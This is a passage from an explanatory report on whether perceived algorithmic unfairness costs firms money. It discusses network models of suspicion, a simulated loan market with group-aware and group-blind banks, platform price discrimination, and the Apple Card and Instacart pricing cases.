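How far suspicion spreads depends on how easily people believe each other. Suppose customers talk in groups of five who know different applicants. If one suspicious member is enough to convince the group, 85% of customers end up suspecting the fair firm and 65% the biased one. If it takes a majority, the figures fall to 18% and 5%. A few people with large audiences can also spread suspicion widely. *Algorithmic Bias in Service* opens with accusations posted on Twitter in November 2019 by two technology entrepreneurs, David Heinemeier Hansson and Steve Wozniak.

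Groups can also differ in how fair they think a decision is because their members know different numbers of people. Charpentier (2025), in *Perceived Fairness in Networks*, assumes that people feel fairly treated if their own result is at least as good as the average among their contacts. A rejected person therefore feels wronged if even one contact is accepted. Suppose a lender satisfies demographic parity by accepting half of each group. If members of A have two contacts each and members of B have five, 37.5% of A and 48% of B feel unfairly treated.

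Charpentier also argues that segregation between groups widens the gap in perceptions even under parity, but the support for this is weak. Charpentier notes that the main term in the formula disappears under parity. The simulation doesn't satisfy parity, because it gives one group results about 0.23 higher on average on a scale from roughly 0 to 1.

Segregation can even hide real discrimination. Suppose the lender accepts 30% of group A and 70% of group B, the groups are equally large, and everyone has three contacts. If the groups mix freely, 61% of A feel unfairly treated. If people know only members of their own group, the share falls to 46%, because A's rejected members know fewer people who were accepted.

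### What a watchdog can correct

Zubcsek and colleagues propose an independent watchdog. They tested the idea with an agent-based model, a simulation of many interacting consumers, and found that a watchdog may help correct mistaken beliefs about bias. In the example with two firms, a watchdog could publish the acceptance rates, 50% and 50% at one firm and 90% and 100% at the other, so that consumers wouldn't need to guess from four acquaintances. The fair firm has good reason to want this scrutiny, while the biased firm benefits from the confusion.

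Published figures help only if people accept the watchdog's definition of fairness. In the example of the lender with twenty applicants, equal opportunity led to acceptance rates of 40% in A and 70% in B. Customers can see who got a loan but not who would have repaid, so they would suspect bias, and the published acceptance rates would seem to confirm it. The watchdog would need to estimate true positive rates without knowing whether rejected applicants would have repaid, and then publish and explain them.

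Figures that let people compare themselves with the whole population would not satisfy everybody either. In Charpentier's model, every rejected person who can make that comparison still feels unfairly treated, because they did worse than average. Parity would at least make this feeling equal across the two groups.

### From ratings to actions

Most of the experiments above asked people to rate invented companies, so participants gave up nothing by expressing disapproval. People can behave very differently when they have to give something up. Wang and colleagues cite an experiment in which people chose between giving resources to their group and keeping them. The group received 75% of the resources when the choice was public and 30% when it was private. People mostly choose a bank in private, so surveys may overstate how much they will give up for fairness to others.

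Outrage and perceived unfairness don't always change what people demand or do. Among 155 Norwegian technology workers, Bigman and colleagues found less outrage at an algorithm than at a person, but no significant difference in how strongly the workers wanted the company to apologise, carry out an internal audit or try to hire more women. In the loan game, Gemalmaz and Yin found no reliable drop in applications from people who thought the lender unfair.

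The experiments also made bias unusually easy to notice. Wang and colleagues' participants had to answer quiz questions about the error rates before they could continue, while a real customer might never see a table of them. The 0.40-point penalty is therefore better evidence of how people react to bias they know about than of how much a biased firm's rating would fall.

Average ratings can also understate the risk to an organisation, because a few determined people may be enough to stop a project. In St. Paul, Minnesota, a public outcry over possible bias against children of colour stopped an algorithm for predicting juvenile delinquency. People could object without being customers of the organisation or having already been judged by the algorithm.

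## Can perceived unfairness cost a firm more than a biased algorithm earns?

A customer who thinks an algorithm is unfair costs the firm money only when she acts on that belief, for instance by applying elsewhere or by complaining until the firm drops a profitable practice. The firm then has to weigh that loss against what the algorithm earned. Ukanwa and Rust estimate both amounts in *Algorithmic Bias in Service*, using a simulated loan market where a bank that uses group membership competes with one that ignores it.

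### Equal scores, different estimates

Each applicant has a true quality, meaning how much a loan to that person is worth to the bank, and a score, which measures quality with some error. Quality is higher on average in group B than in group A. The group-aware bank combines the score with what it knows about the applicant's group:

estimated quality = *w* × score + (1 − *w*) × group average,

*w* = variance of quality / (variance of quality + variance of the error).

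If scores had no error, *w* would be 1 and the bank would ignore the group. The noisier the score, the more the bank relies on the group average.

Ukanwa and Rust take their figures from American credit data. Average quality is 723 in B and 640 in A, the mean credit scores of white and Black consumers, and the bank breaks even at 620. Suppose quality and error both have a standard deviation of 45.5 points, so *w* is 0.5. Two people apply, one from each group, and both score 590:

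B: 0.5 × 590 + 0.5 × 723 = 656.5,

A: 0.5 × 590 + 0.5 × 640 = 615.

The bank accepts the first and rejects the second. The gap is 41.5 points at every score, which is half the difference between the group averages. With a more reliable score (*w* = 0.76), the gap would shrink to about 20 points.

This bank is following the unconstrained rule, and it needs no prejudice to do so. Members of A who score 590 really are less valuable to it, on average, than members of B who score 590. The competing bank satisfies equal treatment by pooling everyone into one population. If B makes up 78% of the population, the formula gives these results:

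| Bank | Threshold, A / B | Selection rate, A / B | Selection rate overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group-aware | 600 / 517 | 73% / 99.9% | 94% |
| Group-blind | 566 / 566 | 87% / 99% | 97% |

The group-blind bank makes worse predictions but accepts more people, and its success in the simulation comes from the second fact.

### What people learn from their contacts

Nobody in the model knows that the banks use algorithms or suspects bias. A person who wants a loan asks her contacts whether each bank has ever offered them one. She favours the bank that has offered loans to a larger share of them, though distance and chance also affect her choice. The answers of close friends count for more, and so may those of members of her own group.

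Suppose she has six equally close contacts, three from each group. The group-aware bank has lent to one from A and all three from B, and the group-blind bank has lent to two from each. If she counts everyone equally, both banks have lent to 67% of her contacts. If people count their own group double, the group-blind bank's rate is still 67% for everyone, but the group-aware bank's rate is 56% for a member of A and 78% for a member of B. B's members, who are the more profitable customers, therefore go to the group-aware bank if they listen mainly to their own group.

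The model treats a contact whom a bank rejected the same as one who never applied. It therefore leaves out warnings, anger and boycotts, which could make the cost of bias larger than the model's estimate. It does include a snowball effect, in which a bank that has served more people attracts more applicants and so serves even more people.

Ukanwa and Rust assume a strong response. In the middle of the range they tried, the odds of a person choosing one bank over another are 2.7 times as high if it has served a share of their contacts that is 10 percentage points larger. Participants in Gemalmaz and Yin's loan game reacted far more weakly to bigger differences in their chances of getting a loan, although they had no second lender to choose.

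### Demand moves to the group-blind bank

For the social network, Ukanwa and Rust used the Facebook friendships of 787 first-year students at the Technical University of Denmark. The women, 22% of the students, represented group A. Each month, between 0.4% and 3.8% of people looked for a loan and chose among the two banks and an unnamed alternative. They ran the five-year simulation 5,760 times, varying the reliability of the scores and the influence of word of mouth.

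| Average over five years | Group-aware bank | Group-blind bank |
|---|---|---|
| Selection rate, A / B | 69% / 98% | 87% / 97% |
| Applications | 471 | 503 |
| Total profit | 41,365 | 43,230 |
| Profit per application | 87.7 | 85.9 |

The group-aware bank earned more at first, but the group-blind bank overtook it after five months on average. In 95% of the runs where the group-blind bank overtook it, this happened within 22 months.

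A bank earned about 2% more per application by using group membership, but it ended up with 6% fewer applications. In this market, a firm earns less overall if such an algorithm drives away more than about 2% of its applicants. The threshold is low because the algorithm is only slightly more accurate.

Most of the damage came from group B, which the algorithm favours. Members of A supplied only about 7% of either bank's profit, so losing them all would have little effect on a bank's profit. Members of B accounted for more than four-fifths of the group-blind bank's lead in profit, and some of them had heard about its approvals from contacts in A.

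Luck also matters a lot in individual runs, which the averages don't show. The banks are placed at random in the simulated city, and a bank near many customers does well whatever its algorithm. Judging by the spread of the results, the group-blind bank finished with the higher profit in only about 55% of the runs, so a manager watching one market for five years could easily draw the wrong conclusion.

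### What the reversal depends on

Ukanwa and Rust found that word of mouth affected profit only when banks competed. When one bank had a monopoly, the group-aware algorithm earned more. Word of mouth also had no effect when both banks used the same kind of algorithm, because neither then had a better record with anyone's contacts. So if every lender in an industry used group averages, word of mouth would put no pressure on them until one of them stopped.

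People also have to listen to members of the other group. The group-aware bank's profit rose when people gave more weight to their own group, although this gain disappeared in a simulated network with a few very popular members. The group-blind bank gained when B was a larger share of the population. Ukanwa and Rust attribute this to members of A influencing members of B. A larger share of B probably also helps by raising the pooled average, which lowers the group-blind bank's threshold. If B were 40% of the population instead of 78%, that threshold would be about 590 and the bank would accept 78% of A instead of 87%.

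The third condition gets less attention in the paper. Both groups are profitable on average at a break-even point of 620, so both banks accept nearly everybody. Suppose the banks sold a premium card and broke even at 700:

| Bank | Threshold, A / B | Selection rate, A / B | Selection rate overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group-aware | 760 / 677 | 3% / 76% | 60% |
| Group-blind | 697 / 697 | 19% / 66% | 55% |

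The group-blind bank now turns away more members of B than it gains from A. The group-aware bank approves more applicants overall, so word of mouth would probably favour it, even though it rejects almost everyone in group A. The reversal may therefore hold for ordinary loans but not for elite universities or selective employers.

Finally, nobody's quality or score changes. The group-blind bank lends to members of A who score between 566 and 600, and their expected quality in the first example is between 603 and 620, just below break-even. If those loans also tended to lower the borrowers' scores, as loans to weak applicants do in Liu and colleagues' model, the bank would face worse applicants in later years, or better ones if the loans helped people. The group-aware bank's threshold for A is also fixed, though a real bank that saw applications falling could relax it and remove much of its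 rival's advantage.

### When a discount for some drives others away

The two banks charge everyone the same price. A seller can also treat people unequally by charging more to those willing to pay more, and the people who object are then its best customers. Su and Li (2026), in *Consumer Fairness Concerns and Price Discrimination of Two-Sided Platforms*, ask why some online platforms hold back from doing this while others ignore the complaints. (Their groups differ in willingness to pay, for example because some customers are loyal, and need not be groups that the law protects.)

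In the model, a monopoly platform connects buyers with sellers and charges both for each transaction. High-value buyers are willing to pay between β_H and β_H + 1, low-value buyers between β_L and β_L + 1, and sellers between θ and θ + 1, with people spread evenly over each range. If the two kinds of buyer face prices *p*_H and *p*_L, demand from high-value buyers is

1 + β_H − *p*_H − γ(*p*_H − *p*_L),

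where γ is the extra cost they feel for each unit of price gap. A cut in *p*_L therefore loses the platform some high-value buyers even if their own price stays the same.

Provided the platform serves some but not all of each group, it does best to charge all buyers the same price if

θ ≥ [(3 − γ)β_H − (3 + γ)β_L] / 2γ − 2.

The same equations give an equivalent condition that is easier to interpret. The platform charges a single price if

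γ × (buyer's price + seller's fee) ≥ price gap it would choose if nobody minded,

with the price and fee on the left taken at their best values under a single price. Every high-value buyer who leaves takes both payments away. A platform that earns a lot from its sellers has more to lose from each departure, so it takes complaints from buyers more seriously.

Suppose high-value buyers would pay $4 to $14 for a transaction, low-value buyers $2 to $12, and sellers up to $10.

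| Cost felt per dollar of price gap | Price gap the platform chooses |
|---|---|
| None | $1.00 |
| 5 cents | $0.59 |
| 12.5 cents | $0.04 |

In the last row, buyer and seller together would pay $7.67 under a single price, and 12.5% of that is 96 cents, just under the dollar the platform would like to add. If sellers were willing to pay $1.50 more, the two payments would total $8.17, 12.5% of that would be $1.02, and the platform would give up the gap altogether. Mild resentment is enough here because the two kinds of buyer differ by only $2 in what they would pay. A platform would keep a gap despite much stronger resentment if some people would pay many times what others would.

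The effect weakens if low-value buyers enjoy paying less than others, because the discount then attracts some extra sales. It can strengthen when there are more high-value buyers. Su and Li connect this with Meituan, a Chinese food delivery platform that began responding to complaints about unfair prices in 2020, the year its loyal membership tripled.

Their other cases fit the theory but don't test it well. They describe Takeaway.com as charging all customers a flat rate because it earns more from small restaurants that depend on it, and Uber Eats as tailoring prices because its better-known restaurants can find customers elsewhere. But the delivery commissions they quote overlap, at 20–25% for Takeaway.com and 15–30% for Uber Eats. They also say Booking.com discriminates more than Expedia, partly on the grounds that its prices change about 22% faster. But prices that change quickly may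 just follow demand, with everyone who looks at the same moment seeing the same price.

Su and Li cite an estimate that Netflix could raise its revenue by about 13% if it inferred people's willingness to pay from their browsing. They also cite reports that many platforms have discriminated on price without losing market share, which suggests that buyers often don't notice, don't mind enough or have no better alternative.

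### The Apple Card complaints

In November 2019, the entrepreneurs Hansson and Wozniak complained that the Apple Card's algorithm had given them better credit terms than their wives, although each couple shared the same financial history. The two men had more than a million followers between them. According to Ukanwa and Rust, other users had shared their posts over 13,000 times by May 2021, and the publicity led New York's regulators to investigate.

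In March 2021 the New York State Department of Financial Services reported that it had found no evidence of unlawful discrimination against women in data on nearly 400,000 New York applicants for the card. It did criticise Goldman Sachs, the bank that issued the card, for its customer service and lack of transparency. A couple who share their money can still have different individual credit records, and a customer who knows only the two credit limits can't tell whether that is why the limits differ.

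Apple and Goldman Sachs may have lost customers because of the complaints, even though the regulator cleared the lending decisions. That loss would be hard to measure. The card had been on sale for only about three months, so there was no ordinary year of applications to compare with, and the publicity was nationwide, so there was no unaffected region to use as a control. Share counts measure how much attention the posts got, but many people who shared them may never have considered getting the card.

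### Instacart's price tests

More figures are available for the American grocery delivery company Instacart. For *Same Cart Different Price* (2025), Groundwork Collaborative, working with Consumer Reports and the journalism organisation More Perfect Union, asked volunteers in September 2025 to fill identical baskets from the same store at the same time. Of 437 submissions, 193 were complete and correct enough to use.

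About 74% of the items appeared at more than one price. For those items, the highest price was on average 13% above the lowest, and at most 23% above. Shoppers at one Washington store saw prices between $3.99 and $4.79 for the same dozen eggs. Basket totals varied by about 7%, which the investigators equated to roughly $1,200 a year for a household of four. A household would lose that much only if it always saw the most expensive basket instead of the cheapest. If Instacart assigned prices at random, as it said it did, high and low prices would partly cancel out over a year.

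The investigators found no meaningful link between the prices people saw and their age, race, gender, income or previous use of Instacart. The small sample of volunteers could have missed a modest link, but the evidence suggested that the price differences came from random tests, which disadvantage no group. Yet in a survey that accompanied the investigation, 72% of recent Instacart users didn't want the company to charge people different prices for any reason, according to James (2026), in *Full list of companies FTC probing over "personalized pricing"*.

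Instacart first defended the tests as small, short and random, and said that only ten retailers used them. It ended them on December 22, within weeks of the report. In its announcement, it conceded that the tests had "missed the mark for some customers" and denied ever basing them on personal data or individual behaviour. Retailers can still charge different prices at different stores and offer targeted promotions.

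In October 2026 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) ordered nine companies, including Instacart, to explain how they set prices. James notes that this is a study, not a finding that anyone broke the law. That month, the delivery company DoorDash agreed to buy Instacart for $65 a share, according to CBS News' *DoorDash gobbles up Instacart in $17 billion deal*.

### Lost customers, legal costs and abandoned revenue

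A headline figure for Instacart's losses could easily mix up several different costs.

Instacart did not visibly lose large numbers of customers after the report. In the last quarter of 2025, orders rose 16% to 89.5 million and customer retention improved, according to the market commentary *Story Stocks*. But only about three weeks of that quarter came after the report. If the publicity had reduced Instacart's orders by 5% in those weeks, it would have lowered growth for the whole quarter from 17.3% to 16%, a difference no outsider could have detected. The company also ended the tests quickly, which removed the main reason to leave.

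**Legal costs.** In the same month, Instacart agreed to pay $60 million to settle an FTC case about false advertising, refunds and subscriptions (Diallo, 2025, *FTC Says Instacart to Pay $60 Million in Lawsuit Settlement*). The settlement was therefore not a cost of the price tests. The FTC had separately asked for information about the pricing tool, and answering such a demand takes lawyers' time even if the FTC takes no further action.

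Instacart bought Eversight, the company behind its pricing tool, for $59 million in 2022, according to SiliconANGLE's *Instacart shuts down dynamic AI pricing experiments following scrutiny of its tests* (2025). Instacart advertised that the tool could raise a store's sales by 1–3%. Figures published by Finviz imply that shoppers spent about $37 billion through Instacart in 2025, of which the company kept about 10% as revenue. If every retailer had used the tool and the advertised gains were real, the tool would have added $37–112 million a year to Instacart's revenue. Only ten retailers took part, so Instacart probably lost far less than that by ending the tests.

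These figures give a rough idea of whether the tests were worth the risk. If a tool raises spending per customer by a fraction *g*, it reduces total sales once the fraction of customers who leave exceeds *g*/(1 + *g*). For a gain of 3%, that is 2.9% of customers. But if the ten retailers accounted for a fifth of Instacart's sales, the gain across the platform would be only 0.6%, while customers of every retailer might hear the news and leave. Losing about one customer in 170 would cancel the gain. On that arithmetic, ending the tests was sensible for a company that cared only about profit, even without evidence that anybody had left.

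Instacart's shares fell about 10% in after-hours trading when Godoy reported the FTC's inquiry into the pricing tool. At the following February's share price, a 10% fall would have taken nearly $900 million off the company's value, about fifteen times what it had paid for Eversight. But the fall is a poor measure of reputation cost, because investors may have feared fines, or new laws against a wider range of pricing practices, more than the loss of customers.

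A raw fall in price also includes whatever else happened that day. Economists use an event study to remove at least the movement of the market:

abnormal return = actual return − return expected from the market's movement.

If a share usually moves 1.5% for every 1% move in the market, and the market fell 1% on a day when the share fell 10%, the abnormal return is −8.5%. Even a careful event study could not easily separate the effect of the inquiry from that of the settlement, because news of both came at almost the same time. Averaging over many firms accused of algorithmic unfairness on different dates would give a more convincing estimate, because unrelated news would tend to cancel out.

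The shares later recovered. They rose to $38.50 after the company reported its results in February, and DoorDash's offer was 69% above that. The offer can't show that the episode cost the company nothing, because a takeover price reflects far more than customers' opinions, including what the buyer expects to gain from owning a rival. But it does make it unlikely that the episode ruined the company permanently.

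### When reputation fails to restrain a firm

Customers can't punish a firm for unequal treatment they can't see. Instacart told retailers on its website that shoppers didn't know they were in an experiment, and hundreds of volunteers had to compare their screens at the same moment to expose one such experiment. A shopper on her own sees only one price for eggs. Likewise, a rejected borrower doesn't see the scores of the people the bank accepted.

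A practice that would cost a firm heavily if exposed can still be profitable when exposure is unlikely. Suppose a hidden practice earns a firm $1 million a month, exposure would cost it $50 million, and the chance of exposure is 1% each month. The expected cost is $0.5 million a month, so the practice is profitable. If journalists or regulators raised the chance to 5%, the expected cost would rise to $2.5 million a month and the firm would do better to stop. More frequent checks can therefore deter a firm even if its customers would be no angrier than before.

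Disclosure helps only if people can use what it tells them. New York requires many companies to announce that an algorithm set a price using the customer's personal data, but as Groundwork Collaborative points out, the notice doesn't reveal which data the company used or whether the data raised or lowered the price. In Su and Li's simulations, buyers as a whole are better off when the platform hides the price gap, because low-value buyers get lower prices and nobody feels resentful. Su and Li thus treat not knowing as a benefit, but many people would want to know about the gap anyway.

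Customers also need a competitor to switch to. In 2020 the International Baccalaureate, which runs school-leaving exams in many countries, cancelled its exams because of the pandemic and used an algorithm to assign results, based partly on past results at each student's school. Ukanwa and Rust describe a high-ranking student and native Spanish speaker at a mostly poor, minority school who received a failing mark in Spanish. Her school's record was used like the group average in the bank's formula. She couldn't switch to another exam board. Students protested, and the organisation publicly promised to reduce bias, so people who can't leave may still have some influence if enough of them complain.

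DoorDash's planned acquisition of Instacart may soon leave grocery shoppers with less choice too. The companies run the two largest grocery delivery platforms in the United States (Washenko, 2026, *DoorDash acquires Instacart in $17 billion delivery service merger*), and both are among the nine companies in the FTC's study. Law360's *Tech Prices, Driver Networks Hang Over DoorDash Tie-Up* reports that antitrust observers expect close scrutiny of the deal. If the deal goes through, a shopper who dislikes one platform's prices could find that the obvious alternative has the same owner. She could still shop in person, though this is harder for some people.

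People may also punish the wrong firm. Some of the baskets in the Instacart tests came from Target stores, but Target said it had no business relationship with Instacart and didn't dictate the prices there. Instacart acknowledged that it copied Target's public prices and added its own charge, and that it had been testing different amounts for that charge. A shopper who saw two prices for the same pasta under Target's name could reasonably have blamed Target.

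Such mistakes weaken a firm's incentive to be fair, which depends on how much *more* suspicion the firm attracts by being biased. In the example based on Zubcsek and colleagues' argument, more customers suspected the fair firm than the biased one, because the fair firm rejected more people. It could improve its reputation by accepting more people but would gain nothing by becoming fairer.
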